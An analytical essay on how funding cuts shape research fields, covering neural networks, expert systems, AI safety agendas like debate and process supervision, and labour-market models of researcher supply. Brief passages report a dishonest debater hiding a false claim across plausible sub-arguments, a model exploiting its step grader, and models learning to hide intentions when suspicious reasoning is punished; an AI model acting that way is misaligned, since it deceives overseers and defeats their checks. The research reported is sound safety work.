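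Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and its reinvention to 1976 and again to the 1980s, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. By those dates, the core of the method was already in print when Widrow gave up for lack of a way to train multilayer networks, but nobody in his group knew that it applied to their problem.

Backpropagation did not bring success at once either, which Hooker blames on the computers. An ordinary processor works through instructions mostly one at a time and fetches its data through a single narrow channel, whereas a neural network needs huge numbers of multiplications that could run at the same time. Graphics chips, which companies had developed largely for video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats.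 A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

Steady funding might have brought some of this forward. From 1969 to 1986 the field had no widely known way to train several layers, and finding one took thought but little equipment. More researchers, or more contact with other fields, might well have saved ten years. From 1986 until about 2012 the method was well known, and the obstacle was hardware. Several groups built special machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy* makes a similar point about earlier decades, when a network built in hardware would have needed an unaffordable area of silicon. Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's grants at the Office of Naval Research, also thought that a large machine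 in the 1960s would have been pointless.

Starting on the method earlier would probably have brought the final success forward by much less than ten years, because the graphics chips would still have arrived when they did. But more people in the field would have been ready to use them. The contraction did real damage, though far less than the gap of four decades between *Perceptrons* and the deep learning boom might lead readers to think.

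### Expert systems

Symbolic AI, which had won the contest of the 1960s, went through its own contraction in the late 1980s. Its main commercial product was the expert system. Developers interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into if-then rules, which a general program chained together to reach a conclusion. The most famous expert system, XCON, started with 480 rules and converted orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing plans. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts total investment in expert systems in 1985 at about $1 billion.

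Expert systems were hard to maintain. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own, which few other companies could afford. Senator adds that the systems became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, could not learn, and often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed illnesses well saved doctors little time, because they spend little of their day on diagnosis. Companies and governments withdrew their support. At the main conference on deployed AI systems, 8 of 21 papers had "expert" in the title in 1991, compared with 1 of 17 in 1995.

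Expert systems seem to have declined for good reason. An article in Communications of the ACM compares them with relational databases, which also began as a bold and disputed idea, came out of well-regarded laboratories, and reached the market through startups close to universities. Databases flourished, but most buyers of expert system software could not make good use of it. The useful parts of expert systems survived in other products, including databases, which added features for processing rules. The difficulty of writing rules by hand also led some researchers to work on programs that learn from data.

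The Cyc project is a test of what persistence would have achieved. Doug Lenat began it in 1983 to give a computer everyday common sense by writing it down. He expected this to take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could teach itself by reading. An industrial consortium provided 400 researchers and more than $500 million. When the consortium began to fail, a private company took over the project in 1994. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules but never became able to teach itself. The programs that now learn by reading use neural networks.

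The cuts did hurt some neighbouring work. The Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987, although research it had paid for at Carnegie Mellon became an important basis for later ones. "Artificial intelligence" also became an awkward label for a grant application, and neural network researchers described their field as machine learning or pattern recognition. However, IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave these researchers the computing power they needed.

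### Safety via debate

AI safety is too young to have a case as clear as neural networks, but two of its ideas have faded and come back. The first is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and the hope was that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A judge can't check the whole of a long argument, but the debaters can split each disputed claim into smaller ones and follow only the branch they disagree about, until they reach a point the judge can check. In a toy experiment, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

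By early 2021 all three had left OpenAI. Shortly before, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes and Christiano had described a serious flaw in debate, drawing on debates between people. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible pieces, so that at least one must be wrong but neither side can say which. The judge then sees an argument that nobody has refuted, just as in an honest debate.

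Work on debate slowed at OpenAI, but no cut ended it. Irving took the idea to DeepMind and later to the UK AI Security Institute, and a group at New York University tested it with human debaters. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues in that group found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they had no time to read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues reported better results with longer debates. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

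By then language models could argue well enough to replace the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between models raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%. A broader study that year by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind was less encouraging. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every kind of task, but they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had read something the judges had not. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate that avoids obfuscated arguments under certain assumptions.

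The quiet period lasted perhaps two or three years and probably did little harm, because the models of 2020 could not have conducted these debates. Debate resembles neural networks in that respect, but nobody has yet shown that it works where safety researchers most need it, on questions that the judges could not settle any other way.

### Step-by-step supervision

The second idea came largely from Ought, a nonprofit that studied whether people could answer hard questions by breaking them into parts. Each participant worked briefly on one small part without seeing the rest. If this method worked, people might be able to supervise an AI system's work on problems too large for any one person to check. Ought later stopped these experiments and built Elicit, an AI research assistant, which became a separate company in 2023. Ought's staff made that choice themselves and brought the idea to Elicit.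 In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should train AI by checking its steps and not only its results.

OpenAI tested a version of this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which cites their essay. Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems and used them to train a model to grade steps. They trained a second model to grade solutions by their final answers. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each grader selected the one it scored highest. The step grader's selection was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other grader.

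In the summer of 2023, step-by-step grading looked completely vindicated, but within two years it looked much less so. In its 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed the method among its unsuccessful attempts. It was hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers, with great success. OpenAI also found that punishing suspicious reasoning teaches a model to hide its intentions, which is another reason to be careful about rewarding steps. Step-by-step grading may recover again, particularly for work whose results nobody can check, but 2023 was too early to draw a lesson from it.

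### How often dropped ideas come back

People remember these stories because the ideas returned. In the years when he worked on his last perceptrons, Rosenblatt also tested whether memories could be transferred between rats. That idea faded too, and hardly anyone now cites its neglect as a warning to funders. A list of famous revivals leaves out the ideas that were rightly abandoned, so it can't show how often closing a line of research is a mistake.

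Citation studies give some idea of the base rate. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then becomes widely cited. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* quotes an earlier estimate of 1.3 such papers per 10,000. Anthony van Raan, who coined the term in 2004, found about one in 10,000, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*.

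These rates depend on the cutoff between sleeping and waking. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided using a cutoff in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. On a graph of a paper's citations per year, they drew a straight line from the year of publication to the peak year. They then added up how far the actual citations fell below the line, dividing each year's gap by that year's citations if there were more than one. A paper whose yearly citations rise steadily by one scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then ten in the next scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. They found a continuous range of scores with no natural boundary, which suggests that late recognition is more common than the earlier counts implied.

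*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being rediscovered falls steeply with time. Ke's collaborator Filippo Radicchi told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years will probably never get any. Papers that were rediscovered often had to wait for a tool. Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) describes physics papers that were neglected for decades until better experimental techniques revived them, much as graphics chips revived neural networks.

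A funder can't use one in 10,000 as the chance that a closed agenda was valuable, because most papers were never going to matter, while an agenda that once had a team and a budget has already passed some kind of test. A count of revivals also misses good ideas that nobody went back to. Suppose funders close 100 agendas, five of which would have succeeded, and later researchers revive two of the five. A historian who looks only at the two revivals will think closures are usually mistakes, while a funder who sees that 98 agendas were never revived will think 98% of the closures were right, when the true figure is 95%. Agent foundations and sparse autoencoders may or may not prove valuable.

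The reason an agenda failed probably predicts its later value better than any base rate does. Neural networks in 1965 lacked one thing, a way to train hidden layers, and everyone in the field could name it. Debate in 2020 lacked both models that could argue and an answer to obfuscated arguments. Such ideas can quickly become promising when somebody supplies the missing part. Expert systems, by contrast, became more expensive to maintain as they grew, and no single invention was likely to fix that.

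### What it costs to keep an idea alive

The cheapest way to preserve an agenda is to write it down, including what failed and what would have to change before it is worth trying again. At a salary of $150,000, a month of one researcher's time costs $12,500, so a funder could pay for records of fifty closed agendas, at a month each, for $625,000.

Backpropagation was in print for years, but the people who needed it were reading other journals. AI systems that search widely may now help researchers find such work more often. But they can't find what nobody wrote down, and a description of a method rarely conveys the judgment of someone who has used it.

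Keeping people is more reliable but costs more. One full-time researcher for each of the fifty agendas would cost $7.5 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But the field is short of able researchers, and diverting fifty of them would be a serious loss. Employing each of them for one day a week would cost $1.5 million a year and take the time of ten full-time researchers. Neural networks survived the 1970s in roughly this way, because researchers studying the brain or psychology had a reason to keep using them. A funder who closes an agenda could offer its former members the same part-time arrangement for a few years, starting with the agendas that failed because a single tool was missing and that have the least written down.

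## What contractions do to people deciding whether to enter

An agenda that survives on a few part-time researchers will eventually need new people, who take years to train. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably look for a first research job after 2030. Nobody knows how much money the field will have by then, so the student's most obvious guide is today's jobs and grants. If funders make cuts this year, fewer people may start training, and the shortage would appear only when those people would have finished.

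### The cobweb model

Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) described this lag in engineering. An engineer's pay depends on how many engineers are looking for work now, but the number graduating depends on pay about four years earlier, when they chose their course. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) gives the creation of NASA in 1958 as an example of a sudden rise in demand. New engineers can't be trained immediately, so pay jumps and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts too many students, and four years later people talk of a glut. The model is named for the cobweb shape these swings make on a graph of pay against the number of engineers.

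A funding cut sets off the same process in reverse. Suppose a field takes on 60 new researchers a year at a starting salary of $90,000. Each additional recruit lowers the salary by $1,000, and each additional $2,000 in salary attracts one more recruit a year. If W is the salary in thousands of dollars and N is the number of recruits a year, then W = 150 − N and N = 15 + W/2, where the second equation uses the salary from four years earlier. A funding cut then lowers what employers will pay for any given number of recruits by $30,000, so W = 120 − N.

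| Time | New researchers | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 60 | $90,000 |
| Year of the cut | 60 | $60,000 |
| 4 years later | 45 | $75,000 |
| 8 years later | 52 or 53 | $67,500 |
| 12 years later | About 49 | $71,250 |
| Eventually | 50 | $70,000 |

The smaller field has room for 50 recruits a year at $70,000, but only 45 arrive in year 4 because that year's recruits chose the field when pay was lowest. If funding returns in year 2, the same 45 still arrive in year 4. The field could then employ 60 at the old salary, so it is 15 people short and pay rises to $105,000. A brief cut can therefore cause a shortage after it ends.

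Syverson, in a thesis at Virginia Tech, extended Freeman's model to 1986 and found that it tracked engineering enrolment closely. In that model, students expect current pay to last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, agreed that enrolment is "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, but found that a model in which students look ahead fitted the data reasonably well. In their model, students who see crowded engineering schools expect stiff competition when they graduate, and some choose another subject even if pay is currently high. In the example above, students who looked ahead would expect pay to recover to $70,000, and 50 of them would enrol straight away.

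Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments should not subsidize training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than the students do. In AI safety, a large donor does know more than students about its own plans. Students can't plan beyond a cut if they don't know whether the donor expects to resume funding next year. A donor that announces how long a pause will last, and keeps to it, could prevent some of the shortage at almost no cost.

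Looking ahead is also harder for someone considering a doctorate than for most future engineers. The National Research Council's workshop report *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) notes that most engineers need only a four-year degree and work in industry. Doctorates take longer, and turning points in demand show up in the data years late. Research grants also create demand for students to staff laboratories, whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards.

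### When the US health research budget doubled

The best-documented case of that last problem began with an expansion. Between 1998 and 2003 the NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. Congress and the Bush administration then held it roughly flat. By 2007 the budget was 6.6% below its 2004 level after adjusting for consumer price inflation, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

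Laboratories had used the new money to take on students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), while the number of senior scientists running laboratories barely changed. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, show what happened when these recruits and their slightly older colleagues applied for grants of their own:

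| First-time applicants for the main NIH grant | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards | 1,484 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 21.8% | 20.5% | 14.7% |

By 2006, first-time applicants were winning fewer grants than before the doubling, although the NIH's budget was far larger. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs had found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought that at most 20–30% of the additional postdocs of the 2000s could expect a position in academic research. The budget was only part of the cause. The average age of scientists winning their first main grant had risen from 35 to 43 since 1970, and the NIH could have used the new money to reverse that trend but didn't.

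Freeman and Van Reenen explain the shortage of openings with a model economists use for factory investment. A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them a year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If it grows by 100 people a year for four years, it needs 150 recruits in the first year and 165 in the fourth. If it then stays at 1,400, it needs only 70 a year. Openings have fallen by more than half, though nobody has lost a job and the field has not contracted. People who began training during the years of growth are hurt most.

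This matters for AI safety because the field is growing much faster than that. A newcomer who starts a doctorate during the spending boom of 2026 could be in trouble even if budgets only level off. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend slower, steadier growth and a reserve to support researchers when spending slows. Slower growth would delay work that seems urgent to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years, but the field could build a reserve while still growing fast.

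*Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) tested whether biomedical students had anticipated the squeeze. When biomedical scientists' pay rose by 1% relative to the alternatives, enrolment in doctoral programmes rose by about 3.4% in the same year. Pay and job growth six years later, when the students would be graduating, had no detectable effect on enrolment. This favours Freeman's view of students over Ryoo and Rosen's, but weakly, because the test used only eight yearly observations.

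Blume-Kohout and Clack also found that each additional NIH-funded student place was associated with about one additional new student. Enrolment may therefore depend as much on how many places universities could pay for as on what students wanted. If an AI safety training programme doubles its intake after a large grant, it hasn't necessarily become twice as attractive to students.

### Computer science

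After the dot-com crash, unemployment in US science and engineering occupations reached a 20-year high of 4.6% in 2003, then fell to 3.0% in 2004. Students were slower to return. According to the Computing Research Association, the number of new computer science majors at US universities with doctoral programmes in 2007 was about half what it had been in 2000. This is roughly what the cobweb model predicts, although students may also have worried that companies would move programming jobs abroad.

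The latest fall is harder to interpret. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes had dropped by more than 12% that autumn. Students may be reacting to the current shortage of entry-level jobs, or they may expect AI to do most programming eventually. If they are only reacting to the shortage, enrolment should recover when hiring does. In either case, AI safety could have fewer computer science graduates to recruit from in about 2030, for reasons unrelated to its own closures.

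### Intentions and exits since 2025

*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed biomedical doctoral students and postdocs in March 2025, during the cuts to American science. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that 44% thought they were likely to stay in academia, while 66% recalled thinking so six months earlier. The share expecting to stay in the United States fell from 93% to 72%.

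Before 2025, about a quarter of the respondents had answered a question about their satisfaction with the doctorate, and those answers matched their later recollections, which makes it less likely that people were remembering the past as rosier than it was. A bigger worry is that only 916 of more than 13,000 people replied, and anxious people may have been more likely to reply. Sadun also acknowledged that people don't always carry out their stated plans.

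Physics has some data on how many people actually left. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, found that 29% of non-citizens who earned a physics doctorate in the 2024–25 academic year were living abroad the following winter, up from 16% a year earlier. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. But visa policy changed at the same time as funding, and the survey did not record why people left. Physicists who move abroad may also continue doing physics, in which case the United States loses more than the field does.

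*Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026) surveyed American physicists about how the funding changes had affected their research. More than half of each group reported harm, and associate professors were more negative than students. The samples were small and unusual. The 54 professors all held grants from one private foundation, and the 200 students and postdocs were attending conferences for women and gender minorities. Because the survey asked about harm to research, it can't show how many people intended to leave or did leave.

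Its most useful evidence on entry comes from the professors' comments. One had decided to take no new students or postdocs that year, fearing there wouldn't be enough money to pay them until they finished their training. The student who would have had that place may still have been interested in physics. Encouraging messages about careers won't help such a person, but guaranteeing their supervisor's funding might.

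### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

Supporters of pruning could reply that a field does not need everyone who might enter it, and that the people who persist through a setback are the ones worth having. The best-known evidence for this is *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), which compared junior scientists whose NIH applications between 1990 and 2005 scored just above or just below the funding line. The 561 narrow winners received an average of $1.3 million over five years. The 623 who narrowly missed had been similar on every measure in the study, including publications, citations and university standing.

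The near misses drove some people out. A year later, the share of scientists still active in the NIH system was 11.2 percentage points lower among those who had narrowly missed than among the winners. But those who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

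One explanation is that rejection taught people something or made them work harder. Another is selection: weaker scientists gave up after a rejection, leaving a stronger group behind. Wang and colleagues tested for selection by removing winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. To favor the remaining winners, they removed those with many papers but few highly cited ones. The near-miss group still did better, so Wang and colleagues concluded that selection could not explain the whole gap.

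*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the comparison with 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. The advantage reappeared among narrowly rejected applicants who later reapplied, but vanished when the analysis also counted those who never did. The researchers suspect that rejected scientists mostly reapply if their work is going well, while funded scientists reapply regardless. One of the study's reviewers noted that the advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

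An invented example shows how Wang and colleagues' test could fail to rule out selection. It has 100 funded and 100 rejected scientists. In each group, half are strong, with 20% of their papers highly cited, and half are weaker, with 10%. Everyone publishes the same number of papers, and nobody learns anything from rejection.

| Group | Strong scientists left | Weaker scientists left | Highly cited papers |
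|---|---|---|---|
| Funded, after 30 leave at random | 35 | 35 | 15.0% |
| Rejected, after 42 of the weaker ones leave | 50 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Funded, after the test removes 12 more of the weaker ones | 35 | 23 | 16.0% |

The test makes the groups equal in size but leaves a gap between them, because the funded group had already lost 15 strong scientists for unrelated reasons and the rejected group had lost none. Wang and colleagues may still be right about learning, but their test can't rule out selection, and the larger study makes selection the more likely explanation.

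Even if rejection does improve the people who stay, that would not show that it helps a field. The NIH gave the money to other scientists, so the study compares two ways of dividing a budget and doesn't measure the effect of shrinking it. The rejected scientists could also apply in later rounds, and in years six to ten they received about as much NIH money as the winners. An independent AI safety researcher whose only likely funder has closed has no such second chance. Wang and colleagues themselves warned against deliberately putting obstacles in front of junior scientists, because a setback can strengthen only the people it doesn't drive out.

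The findings are more useful as advice on how to reject people. Someone just below the cutoff is about as good as someone just above it, and is less likely to apply again. An AI safety funder or training programme could tell applicants who narrowly missed how close they came and invite them to reapply, which would take a few minutes per person. Arkose, by contrast, closed having received hardly any explanation from the funders who had turned it down.

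### What growth in AI safety can show

AI safety kept growing through the contractions described earlier. A rough census from September 2025 lists technical AI safety organizations, including university groups and company teams, with the year each one started. Leaving out one duplicate gives these totals:

| Year | Founded | Closed | Active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
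| 2022 | 14 | 0 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10 | 0 | 49 |
| 2024 | 15 | 3 | 61 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 0 | 66 |

The equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and similar activities, up from about 100. These estimates come partly from organizations' websites and leave out researchers at universities and companies who do relevant work under another name.

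The census also undercounts closures, because a search done in 2025 mostly finds organizations that survived. It omits Arkose, AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy. One of the three closures it does record is MIRI, which stopped technical research but continued its advocacy. These errors are too small to account for the growth, but the table makes the field look more stable than it was.

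The number of new organizations fell by four in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. A drop that small could be chance, so it doesn't show that the collapse discouraged founders. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, the month of the collapse, and brought AI to the attention of far more people than had ever heard of the FTX Future Fund. The yearly totals can't separate the effects of the funding shock from those of the surge in public interest.

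A field can grow even if contractions deter some people from entering it. Suppose the technical field would have reached 660 people by 2025 without the contractions, and reached 600 with them. It would still have doubled in three years, and nobody would have noticed that 60 people were missing. Growth does rule out the strongest version of the worry, that visible closures would frighten off so many people that the field shrank. But the field could still have lost about a tenth of its potential members, which would be serious if those people were unusually good.

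Comparing parts of the field is more informative than looking at the total. Agent foundations lost its main institutional home when MIRI parted with its team. The census lists only three remaining groups in that area, with about eight people, compared with about 120 people in interpretability. The eight exclude independent researchers, such as some of MIRI's former staff. Even so, hardly any of the field's growth went to agent foundations, which had the most conspicuous closure. Newcomers may have taken the closure as a warning, agreed with MIRI's leaders that the mathematics would take too long, or chosen areas that pay better.

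Money has been the strongest force in the other direction. Coefficient Giving is expected to commit nearly three times as much in 2026 as it did in 2025. But the kind of grant available matters more to newcomers than the total, and the small grants they rely on were scarce for part of 2025.

Full training programmes don't show whether contractions deter applicants, either. Suppose a programme has 100 places and 2,000 applicants, and news of closures puts off 400 of them. The programme still fills its places, and its acceptance rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. If the missing 400 are a random sample of the applicants, the 100 people it admits will be almost as good as before. The value of each lost entrant in the formula for net gain would then be close to zero, because somebody nearly as able takes the place.

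The loss is larger if the people who stay away are the ones with the best alternatives, such as engineers who would have to give up well-paid jobs. It is larger still if they are experienced researchers, because the field is short of people who can lead a team and few similarly qualified people could take their place. Those researchers are also the most likely to know somebody who lost a job in a closure, or to have followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. A contraction can therefore do little harm by deterring applicants to a crowded training programme, but a good deal by deterring people ten years into another career.

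Funders could measure how many people contractions deter directly, instead of inferring it from headcounts. Training programmes have contact details for people who declined an offer, left an application unfinished or never reapplied after a near miss. Funders could use a short questionnaire to ask them what they are doing now and whether worries about funding affected their decision. The questionnaire would reach only people who had come close to entering, and some would misremember their reasons, but it would begin to count people whom the field's growth figures leave out.
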